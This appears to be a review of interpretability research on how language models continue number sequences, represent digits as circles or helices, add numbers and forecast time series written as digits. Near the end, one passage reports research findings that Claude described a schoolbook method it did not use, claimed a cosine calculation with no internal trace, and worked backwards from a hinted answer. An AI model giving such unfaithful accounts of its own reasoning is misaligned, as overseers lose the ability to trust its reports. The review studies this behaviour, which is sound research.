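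The heads must use more than mod-10 features. These features distinguish 3 from 4 but not 3 from 43 or 73, which have the same last digit, so something else has to supply the tens digit. That digit also has to change from 49 to 50. Mod-10 features alone couldn't distinguish January from November, the first and eleventh months.

A more basic limitation is that a successor head increments whatever token it attends to, so after 2 4 6 it would promote 7 rather than 8. The model has to use the earlier members to determine whether to count and by how much, and testing a single head on single tokens doesn't show how it does so. This may not matter for prompts with only one member. Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, found that two heads were largely sufficient to complete "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and similar prompts.

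### A circuit for numerals, number words and months

Lan and colleagues looked for the whole set of components that GPT-2 Small needs to continue longer sequences. They used numerals, number words and months, all limited to 1 through 12 so that the tasks would match. They put each member of a sequence in a short phrase, as in "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in", and used the same phrases for all three tasks. The corrupted prompts changed only the members.

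Lan and colleagues started with the whole model and worked from the last layer to the first, replacing each component's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. They removed the component if the model kept at least 80 per cent of its original performance. They then went through the layers in the other direction, and continued back and forth until they could remove nothing more. They pruned the connections between the remaining components in a similar way. This produced one circuit for each task, and the circuits overlapped a good deal.

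Each head's name gives its layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 4.4 is in the fifth layer. The table gives the percentage of performance lost when a head is removed, first for the pruned circuit and then for the whole model.

| Head | Apparent role | Numerals, circuit | Numerals, whole model | Months, circuit | Months, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens | 44 | 5 | 52 | 30 |
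| 1.5 | Detects members of the same kind | 28 | 14 | – | 13 |
| 4.4 | Detects members in order | 33 | 13 | 73 | 54 |
| 7.11 | Brings sequence information to the last position | 42 | 47 | 45 | 47 |
| 9.1 | Promotes the successor | 35 | 9 | 43 | 44 |

The heads' roles are inferred mainly from their attention patterns. In one test, the prompt contained months in order and numerals in random order. In head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals. In head 4.4, only the months attended to each other, so Lan and colleagues think this head responds to order. At the last position, head 7.11 attends more to recent members than to earlier ones, and head 9.1 attends almost entirely to the latest member. But an attention pattern shows only where a head gets its information, so what heads 1.5, 4.4 and 7.11 pass on is still largely a guess.

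The output of head 9.1 was also tested on the numerals from 1 to 97. The next number was among the head's five strongest outputs in 87 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 3 per cent across all heads. This test is lenient, and other numbers often score nearly as high as the correct one. After 78, for example, the head's top three outputs are 79, 80 and 81.

Given "August", head 9.1's strongest outputs are forms of "eighth" and "ninth". It doesn't turn a month into the next month, though it does produce successors for numerals. Yet removing it from the model reduces performance by 44 per cent on months and only 9 per cent on numerals. Other heads may be able to take over for numerals. For months, the head perhaps contributes a rank, such as "ninth", that a later component converts into "September".

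That component is probably MLP 9, which comes directly after head 9.1 and which Lan and colleagues credit with most of the step to the next member. They write that removing it reduces performance by more than 90 per cent, but their table for the whole model lists drops of 71 per cent for numerals and 84 per cent for both number words and months. These drops are large but not unusual. Removing MLP 0, at the start of the network, reduces performance by 63 per cent on numerals, 96 per cent on number words and 85 per cent on months, probably because this layer completes the encoding of every token.

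The logit lens gives better evidence for the special role of MLP 9. The top prediction changed from the last member to the next one at this layer in 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts, 97 per cent of month prompts and 91 per cent of number-word prompts. When the answer was the number word "ten", the model's top prediction after MLP 9 was often the numeral "10", and it changed to "ten" only in the next layer. In these exceptions, the model seems to find the next number first and then the right way to write it. Lan and colleagues point out that MLP 9 therefore can't be a simple lookup table that maps each member to the next, and that several layers contribute.

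Since Lan and colleagues selected prompts that GPT-2 Small handles well, the circuit can't explain why the model fails on others.

### Does the same circuit do arithmetic?

Lan and colleagues found similar heads among the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B. They tested this model on plain sequences, with numerals only up to 9 because its tokenizer splits 10 into two tokens. Head 5.25 responds to members in order, like GPT-2's head 4.4. Head 20.17 attends to the latest member and promotes its successor, like GPT-2's head 9.1, and removing it from the circuit reduced performance on numerals by 57 per cent. Head 16.0 also mattered for all three tasks, but its role is unclear.

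Lan and colleagues then removed complete sets of about 80 to 90 heads, one set for each kind of sequence, and gave the model 50 prompts of each of several types. The sets came from sequences that count in ones, but after their removal the model failed on 96 to 100 per cent of sequences that count in steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on 92 to 100 per cent of two-digit additions and subtractions. When 100 random heads were removed, it failed on 4 to 28 per cent of these sequences and 20 to 33 per cent of the calculations. They infer that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits.

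The random sets are a weak control for this inference because Lan and colleagues had selected the other sets for their importance, and a random head in a large model usually matters little. Removing the 80 or so heads that matter most for almost any task might also disable the model on other tasks. To rule this out, they would have had to show that the model could still do tasks unrelated to numbers, but every prompt in these experiments involved numbers, months or dates. They also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, which takes a network further from its normal state than replacing them with averages does.

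In GPT-2 Small, Lan and colleagues kept only the MLPs and the heads of a known circuit for completing sentences with the right person's name, then ran the sequence tasks. Performance was below zero, meaning that the model preferred the last member of the sequence to the next one, so the heads for names are not sufficient for counting. The paper lacks a control that tests whether the model needs the heads for counting when it completes names.

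Other results make a general collapse less likely. Without the heads for month sequences, Llama still wrote a numbered list of the months, but it repeated February and August and left out June and July. Without the heads for numerals, it listed the months correctly up to June and then stopped. A model that had lost its general abilities would be unlikely to write these lists. Lan and colleagues also removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 and asked which month comes a given number of months after another. The model then answered incorrectly 37 per cent of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 13 per cent when three random heads were removed. For nine months after August, for example, it answered November instead of May. This effect is much smaller, but so few heads were removed that general damage is a less plausible cause.

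Removing the heads for number words broke 100 per cent of two-digit additions but only 46 per cent of single-digit ones. If addition depended on the counting circuit, one might expect single-digit sums such as 3 + 4 to fail as often. Llama may have memorised the easy sums, or the harder ones may be more sensitive to any damage. The ablations show that two-digit arithmetic needs some of these heads, but not whether the heads do the same thing there as in counting. Finding out how models add numbers would require experiments on addition itself.

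The circuits for different number tasks in GPT-2 Small overlap only partly. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied a "greater than" task, which Lan and colleagues describe as completing a sentence about a war that lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17–, where any ending above 32 is correct. The output of head 9.1 after 78 would suit such a task well, since 79, 80 and 81 would all be correct. Hanna and colleagues found that similar number tasks had similar circuits, but Lan and colleagues found that the circuits for greater-than sequences, decreasing sequences and the alphabet had more differences from their own three circuits than overlaps. If counting up and counting down differ this much in one model, it would be surprising for counting and subtraction to share most of a circuit in another.

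### Counting with base-10 neurons

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2* (Teplica, 2023), a project report, looks more closely at what the MLPs do in a smaller, six-layer relative of GPT-2. This model continues runs such as "147 148 149 150" almost perfectly. Numbers up to 361 are single tokens, so the model has to produce each successor in one forward pass, even when that requires a carry. It still got 86 per cent of the next numbers right with all its MLPs but only six attention heads intact.

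Teplica then ablated individual MLP neurons, each of which contributes one value to the layer's computation, and examined the most important 0.5 per cent. About a third of these respond mainly to the last digit. One is much more active for numbers that end in 1 than for others. Another third vary slowly with the size of the number. One of these is active mostly below 30 and between 90 and 140. Together the two types could supply what the mod-10 features leave out, since they encode both the last digit and the approximate size. Teplica also found neurons with periods of 2, 2.5 and 5. A period-5 neuron in the fifth layer was several times more important than any neuron in another layer, and removing it lowered the probability of the correct number by several percentage points.

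These results make it less likely that the model relies only on a stored list of successors, because such a list would not need neurons that respond in the same way to 31, 141 and 251. But they don't show the procedure the model uses to find the next number. Teplica describes what the neurons respond to and how much the model depends on them, and claims only moderate evidence that the model counts with periodic representations.

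### Why one task can have several circuits

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Different circuits can score equally well. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the same information, and the model's performance is 100 with both, 95 with either one and 40 with neither. A search that removes components as long as performance stays above 80 per cent will remove whichever head it tests first and keep the other. Testing them in the opposite order produces a different circuit with the same score of 95.

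A head's apparent importance depends on which other components are still present. On numerals, removing head 0.1 lowers performance by 5 per cent in the whole model but by 44 per cent in the circuit, where other components have already been removed. Heads 4.4 and 9.1 show the same pattern less strongly. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 Small has backup paths for numerals, and that some of these heads may matter only when other components are missing. On number words, removing head 0.1 lowers performance by 92 per cent even in the whole model. This is odd if the head only detects repeated phrases, because the phrases were the same in both tasks. Either the backup exists only for numerals, or the head does more than detect repeated phrases.

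The circuit found for a task also doesn't always get the highest faithfulness score on that task. On numerals, the circuit for number words retains 87 per cent of the model's performance, while the circuit that Lan and colleagues found for numerals retains 81 per cent. On months, the months circuit retains 80 per cent and the numerals circuit 114 per cent. A score above 100 means that the circuit separates the right answer from the last member more clearly than the whole model does, presumably because the ablations removed heads that reduced this separation. Such a circuit performs the task very well, but it can't be a faithful copy of what the model does.

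Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they found several slightly different circuits with similar scores. They respond that they were searching for small circuits that scored above a threshold rather than the best-performing ones, and that the most important heads appeared in most of the circuits whatever method, measure or dataset they used. This defence is fair for heads such as 7.11, whose removal lowers performance about as much in the whole model as in the circuit, but it is weaker for heads 0.1 and 9.1 on numerals.

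The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement values, as Teplica's study shows. Teplica ablated a head by replacing its output on one run of consecutive numbers with its output on another, such as "325 326 327 328". This changes the information about which numbers the prompt contains but preserves the information that they are consecutive. Ablating head 2.4 this way had almost no effect, but the head seemed very important in an earlier version of the test, which took the replacement outputs from random numbers. Head 2.4 attends to the number one below the current token and, more weakly, to those 11 or 21 below, so it may help to detect counting. Outputs from another consecutive run preserve this signal, while outputs from random numbers remove it, so both measurements can be correct.

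Lan and colleagues also tried other corruptions, including repeated and rearranged members, and the most important components stayed the same. But all of these destroy the order of the sequence, as their random members do, so they are mostly the same test. A replacement like Teplica's, which keeps the order and changes the numbers, might have produced a different list of heads.

Heads are also hard to compare between models, because a head's number identifies it only within its own network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined four sizes of the Pythia model, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. Heads that attend to the previous token, which induction heads depend on, consistently appeared after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Trott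 therefore distinguishes several ways two circuits can be the same: they may perform the same function, form at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions or connect to other components in the same way.

Head 20.17 in Llama-2-7B only approximately matches the function of GPT-2's head 9.1. It promotes the successor in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for head 9.1 on numerals. Eleven other heads in Llama-2-7B also promote successors to some degree.

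## How do language models represent numbers and add them?

To continue 13, 36, 59, a model has to find the difference of 23 and add it to 59, which gives 82. In general, the next member of a linear sequence is

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+(x_n-x_{n-1}),$$

so even the simplest trend takes a subtraction and an addition. Lan and colleagues' ablations suggest that counting and arithmetic share some attention heads, but they don't show how a model adds. Researchers who have looked into this mostly used sums in which both numbers and the answer are single tokens, so that the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

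### Digits in base 10

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the right answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to write 823 or 633 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected only one digit, and often not the last one. If the model stored a number as one quantity, like a position on a ruler, small inaccuracies would instead lead to answers close to the right one, such as 831 or 834.

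They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when only one digit differed. It was wrong in 6 per cent of cases when the units differed, 3 per cent when the tens differed and 8 per cent when the hundreds differed. If the model represented numbers as positions on a ruler, 121 and 221 would be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

These errors suggested that the model stores each digit separately. To test this, Levy and Geva trained a probe for each digit that maps the model's activations to a circle with ten evenly spaced positions, one for each value of the digit. From layer 3 onwards, the probes read every digit correctly for 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases scored below 20 per cent, although base 5 reached 67 and 72 per cent, so this kind of probe can't read just anything it is trained on.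 A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The two models gave similar results even though Mistral, unlike Llama 3, reads numbers digit by digit and must first combine the digits.

Levy and Geva then changed how Llama 3 8B represents digits internally. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change that digit by 5. Flipping the 7 should make the model answer 325. The model gave the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half, for example by changing the right digit but missing its new value by one. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, and an intervention that treats the number as a position on a line succeeded less than 1 per cent of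 the time. So the model uses these circles, but probably not only these. Levy and Geva suggest that it may hold other copies of the number, or that it had already passed some information on before the layer where they intervened.

Researchers have suggested that models may store numbers as digits because digits tolerate noise. If a model stored 120 as a single magnitude, an error of 1 per cent could turn it into about 121, but an error that small would not turn one digit into another.

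### Numbers as positions on circles

The digit circles are closely related to what researchers call Fourier features. These represent a number $n$ by its position on several circles with different periods. On a circle of period $T$, the position is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

which is an angle of $360n/T$ degrees. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees and the position depends only on the last digit. The number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the place of the digit 5. The answer, 95, does end in 5.

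The number 36 is at 129.6 degrees on a circle of period 100, and 59 is at 212.4 degrees. The two angles add up to 342 degrees, which is the position of 95. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a slight error leads to 94 or 96. Neighbours are 36 degrees apart on a circle of period 10, but 85 and 95 share a position there. A network that combines the two circles can tolerate some error on both.

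The period-10 circle is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the last digit. Their circle for the tens digit has ten positions and the period-100 circle has a hundred, but half a turn on either changes the number by 50. A probe could also recover the tens digit from a period-100 circle by dividing it into ten arcs. So Levy and Geva's experiments don't clearly distinguish separate digits from Fourier features, and the two may well describe the same thing.

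Sequences could also be continued using angles. In 13, 36, 59, the last two terms are at 216 and 324 degrees on the period-10 circle, so the next angle is $2\times324-216=432$ degrees. This is equivalent to 72 degrees, the angle for the last digit of 82. But the experiments in this section use single calculations, so they don't show whether models continue sequences this way.

### Do different models learn the same representation?

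In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the input vectors that represent numbers in GPT-2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. They applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern across the numbers into waves, and found strong spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution*, a later paper by the same four researchers and Mikhail Belkin, reports spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every trained model they examined. These included Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several language models that are not transformers, and GloVe, a much older method for turning words into vectors.

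But the spikes also appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A model could therefore have the spikes just because its vectors reflect how common each number is.

A better test is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by the period. For a period of 10, the remainder is the last digit. The researchers trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. The probe's kappa for the last digit was 85 per cent on a transformer but at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM had the larger spike.

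A toy representation makes this less puzzling. It represents each number by the single value $r+Bm$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number formed by the digits before it. For 36, $r=6$ and $m=3$. If $B$ is 0.001, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 5 have values between 5 and 5.1, well away from those that end in 4 or 6. If $B$ is 1, their values range from 5 to 104 and overlap with those of numbers ending in every other digit. In both cases, the average value for each last digit is exactly 1 higher than the average for the next lower digit. The spike depends only on these averages, so it is equally large in both cases.

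In general, let the matrix $S_B$ describe how far apart the group averages are and $S_W$ how widely the members of each group spread around their average. The total size of the spikes for a period is proportional to the trace of $S_B$. How well a linear probe can separate the groups along its best direction $v$ depends on

$$\max_v\ \frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v}.$$

This ratio was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the transformer. A spike is therefore necessary for readable remainders but doesn't guarantee them.

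To find out where readable remainders come from, the researchers altered the training text. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before, the spikes remained but the probe did no better than chance. Exchanging the numbers between texts, which breaks the link between a number and the words around it, lowered the kappa for the last digit from 85 to 29 per cent. Limiting each training sequence to one number instead lowered it from 85 to 45 per cent. So the transformer learned about last digits both from the surrounding words and from other numbers nearby. Its kappa also depended on the training algorithm, and was 72 per cent with AdamW instead of Muon. An LSTM with residual connections like a transformer's also learned readable remainders.

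Large pretrained models represent numbers more similarly than these experiments might suggest. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes almost perfectly recovered the remainders when numbers are divided by 2, 5 and 10.

Tokenisation matters most when a model learns from sums alone. Suppose a tokenizer splits nine-digit numbers into chunks of three digits. Each chunk of the answer is then

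$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching chunks of the two numbers and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. The model can't avoid remainders here, and the researchers found that transformers trained on such sums learned nearly perfect ones for 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into one token, nothing forced the model to use remainders. What it learned varied with the training algorithm and the random starting weights, and the probes stayed near chance.

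Transformers trained on longer sums develop Fourier features without any text, which narrows Zhou and colleagues' earlier conclusion that training on text was crucial. Their sums used only single-token numbers. They trained GPT-2-XL on these sums from scratch and found no Fourier features. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.7 per cent for a version that had learned from ordinary text first. GPT-2 Small reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but 100 per cent when they gave it the number vectors of a pretrained model.

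The base in which numbers are written determines which periods appear. Models trained on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance. The researchers argue that a model can split the problem into two smaller ones in bases 10 and 15, because each is a product of two different primes, but not in base 16, which is a power of 2.

When an answer takes several tokens, the model also has to anticipate carries. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models look ahead only one digit when they add. That is enough for the step from 1.6 to 3.0, but not for 147 + 255 = 402, where the tens add up to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do. A model that looks only at the tens will start the answer with 3 instead of 4.

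### Rough size and remainders

A model can have Fourier features in its number vectors without using them to add. Zhou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2-XL uses them, after further training it on sums of two numbers up to 260. Using the logit lens, they found that the model approaches the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, its top prediction was rarely right but often within 10 of the answer. In later layers, some components favoured numbers near the answer, and others favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, including the answer, 108.

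They then removed waves from the components' outputs. Long waves, with periods above roughly 10, can indicate only the approximate size of the answer, while shorter ones distinguish neighbouring numbers. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent after each removal, compared with 99.7 per cent when nothing was removed.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
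| Long (rough size) | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short (remainders) | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The errors match this division. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size and attention layers mainly find the remainder. The claim about MLPs is well supported, but the claim about attention layers is less clear. Removing the short waves from both lowers accuracy by 73 percentage points, while removing them from each separately lowers it by only 21 and 2 points. The MLPs must therefore be able to find the remainder in many cases when the attention layers can't.

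GPT-2-XL had extra training for this task, so it may not be typical. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which were given only a few example sums in the prompt. The errors were multiples of 10 in 93 per cent of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73 per cent of Phi-2's. All of GPT-4's errors were also multiples of 10, but the researchers had no access to its activations, and an error pattern alone is weak evidence for a mechanism.

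### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without extra training, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the activation for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

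with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and one matrix $C$ for all numbers. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so they call this a generalised helix.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the activation for the right one. At the best layer, patching in the full activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 on average. Patching in the helix's approximation, which describes each number with only nine values, raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. An approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

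The helix did about as well on the task of subtracting 23, so it may also help explain how models continue sequences. It did worse than the nine directions on multiplying by 1.5, so the activations probably contain other information needed for multiplication. The representation also changes abruptly at 100 in GPT-J, which seems to treat three-digit numbers differently.

A transformer can't add two angles just by adding vectors. The sum of the points at 216 and 324 degrees points to 270 degrees, halfway between them, instead of 180. One way to get the right angle is to multiply coordinates, as in

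$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

For 36 + 59 on the period-10 circle, the cosine of the summed angle is $-0.81\times0.81-(-0.59)\times(-0.59)=-1$, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Another way to add the two angles is to double the angle halfway between them. Here that angle is 270 degrees, and doubling it gives 540, which is the same position on the circle as 180. Researchers have found a method of this kind, known as the Pizza algorithm, in tiny transformers trained to add remainders.

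Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models they studied turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum, and call this the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity above but could not isolate this step.

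The helix for the sum, which they found in all three models, is less compelling evidence for the Clock than they believe. The model has to represent the answer in some form before writing it, and if it represents all numbers as helices, the answer will be a helix however the model arrived at it. Even a memorised table of sums could produce a helix.

The individual neurons provide better evidence. About 1 per cent of GPT-J's MLP neurons were enough to complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves and straight lines in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real ones. The formulas depended mainly on $a$ and $b$ for neurons in MLPs 14 to 18 and on $a+b$ for later neurons, which is consistent with the proposed order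 of steps.

All this detailed evidence comes from GPT-J, which gets only 80.5 per cent of the addition problems right. In Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 98 per cent right, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama's more complicated MLPs may be the reason, and that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once.

### Neurons for ranges and remainders

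Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of neurons but found no algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit that accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance on prompts it gets right. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs from the middle of the network onwards compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to produce the answer.

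Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, for example by activating when the first number is even. Each neuron raises the logit of the right answer, 158, only slightly, but more neurons raise it than raise the logit of any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

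A program matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. It counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with those the pattern predicts. The researchers had chosen the patterns after looking at the neurons, so the 91 per cent partly reflects how many kinds of pattern they allowed.

Their ablations are more convincing. Removing all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and hurt prompts that fit the pattern more than prompts that didn't. Removing neurons from all the patterns that fit a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

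The account explains errors less well. If the model failed because it lacked suitable neurons, prompts it answered wrongly should have fewer matching neurons, but they had more. The matching neurons gave the right answer only slightly less total support on those prompts.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's account largely describes the same neurons as Nikankin and colleagues', but in different terms. A neuron whose input follows a wave of period 10 in $a+b$ will be most active for sums with certain last digits, so it looks like a remainder neuron. A neuron whose input combines a wave of period 100 with a straight line can look like a range neuron. The two studies also agree that attention heads mostly move information and that MLPs do the arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues gave attention a larger role, but some late heads in GPT-J only pass on a sum that earlier MLPs computed, and similar heads could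 explain part of Zhou and colleagues' result.

It remains disputed whether the neurons together implement a general procedure. Rotating a circle works the same way for 3 + 4 as for 93 + 94, whereas a collection of heuristics can be good at some sums and poor at others. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, all three models did worse on larger numbers, which fits heuristics somewhat better. This doesn't rule out the Clock, because larger numbers often have three-digit sums, which GPT-J represents differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for the sum, and heuristic neurons would act at that same step. Most plausibly, numbers enter and leave the MLPs as helices, and many overlapping neurons, rather than one exact formula, do the conversion.

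### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, divides addition in a similar way. The researchers identified interpretable features in the model and traced how these influence one another between the prompt and the answer. For 36 + 59, they found that one path approximates the sum while a parallel path determines its last digit exactly.

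Together, the two paths determine the sum. Suppose the first path narrows it to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that it ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry, because the rough estimate already rules out 85. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2-XL, a much less capable model, using a different method. This finding doesn't show whether models use a clock or heuristics, since either could supply the last digit.

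Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. Other paths may therefore contribute to the answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of computing them because no one's writing describes what happens inside a network. An explanation given after the answer is newly generated text, so it can describe a valid way to add 36 and 59 that the model didn't use. Asking a model how it got a number is therefore a poor way to find out.

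Steps that a model writes before its answer can be more informative, because the answer can depend on them, but they aren't always reliable either. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted value. The evidence for this backwards reasoning is stronger than the evidence that Claude skipped the cosine calculation, because the researchers' method misses a lot and may have missed the calculation.

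Bartsch and colleagues ran the rule that GPT-4 stated. The same test would not have exposed the mismatch between the model's explanation of 36 + 59 and how it computed the sum, because the school method and the two parallel paths both give 95. If a model continues 13, 36, 59 with 82 and explains that the difference is 23, the test also can't show whether the model computed that difference, because the explanation is correct either way.

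## Can a language model forecast a time series written as digits?

The sequence 13, 36, 59 has one natural continuation, but past sales don't determine next month's sales exactly. A useful forecast of a noisy series therefore gives probabilities for a range of values. In 2023, Gruver and colleagues showed that ordinary language models can produce such forecasts from a series written as digits. Their method, LLMTime, only converts numbers into text and back, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

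### The LLMTime method

LLMTime first rescales the series, because long numbers take up many tokens. It divides every value by a constant chosen so that a certain percentile of the series, such as the 90th, becomes 1. Some versions also subtract a constant before dividing. With the 90th percentile, a tenth of the values are above 1, so the context includes examples of numbers gaining a digit. This makes it easier for the model to forecast values higher than any it has seen. Dividing by the maximum would be simpler but would provide no such examples, because no value in the context would exceed 1.

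LLMTime then rounds every value to a fixed number of decimals, usually two or three. The decimal point is now always in the same place, so the method drops it to save tokens. Commas separate the time steps. With two decimals, the values 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become "12, 123, 1230, 12300".

GPT-3's tokenizer splits numbers irregularly, so LLMTime puts a space between digits, as in "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0", to give each digit its own token. Llama 2's tokenizer already separates digits, and the added spaces made its forecasts worse, perhaps because they lengthen the text and make it less like the training data.

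Finally, the model continues the text about 20 times, picking each token at random according to its probability, and a program converts the continuations back into numbers. For each future step, the median of the 20 values is the point forecast, and the range of the middle 16 is roughly an 80 per cent interval. Because the method takes the median separately at each step, the forecast path may not resemble any single continuation.

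Gruver and colleagues call these forecasts zero-shot because the model isn't trained on the series, but they did adjust some settings to the data. For GPT-3 on one benchmark, they held back the end of each known history and chose the scaling and precision that gave it the highest likelihood.

The text format also makes missing values easy to handle, since they can be written as "NaN" (not a number). Conventional methods usually need the gaps filled first. On data with gaps, Llama 2 70B had a CRPS similar to that of conventional methods given interpolated values.

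### From digit probabilities to a density

The 20 continuations only approximate the model's forecast distribution, but the token probabilities give it directly. Suppose the next value is between 0 and 1 and the format has two decimals. The first digit selects one of ten bins of width 0.1, and the second selects one of ten bins of width 0.01 inside it. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5 as the first digit, and 3 a probability of 0.4 as the second digit after a 7, the bin from 0.73 to 0.74 has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, ignoring the probability of the comma that ends the number. LLMTime spreads this probability evenly over the bin, so the density there is $0.2/0.01 = 20$. A density can exceed 1 because it has to be multiplied by a width to give a probability.

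With $n$ decimals and a probability of $p_k$ for the bin that contains $x$, the density is

$$p(x)=10^{n}\,p_k .$$

A further correction converts the density back to the original units. If the method divided the series by 50, the density of 20 becomes $20/50 = 0.4$.

This conversion allows language models to be compared with forecasters that output continuous distributions. Multiplying the densities of successive values also gives a likelihood for the whole sequence. Unlike CRPS, this likelihood depends on how the values at different time steps are related.

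Digits can also describe distributions that standard formulas can't. If a shop sells either almost nothing or about 500 items a day, depending on whether it is open, a normal distribution fitted to its sales will centre on a number that almost never occurs. A model that writes digits can put some probability near 0 and the rest near 500. Gruver and colleagues trained a small digit-writing network on 200 samples from each of several irregular distributions, and it matched or outperformed standard methods. That network had not learned from text, so the advantage comes from the digit format.

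### How LLMTime did in 2023

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime with GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B on three benchmarks. One of them, Darts, contains eight real series, and they tested forecasts on the last 20 per cent of each. The baselines were ARIMA (a classical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors), a Gaussian process, three kinds of neural network and PromptCast, an earlier method that prompts a language model for future values in a full sentence. LLMTime had the best CRPS and likelihood overall and on almost every series.

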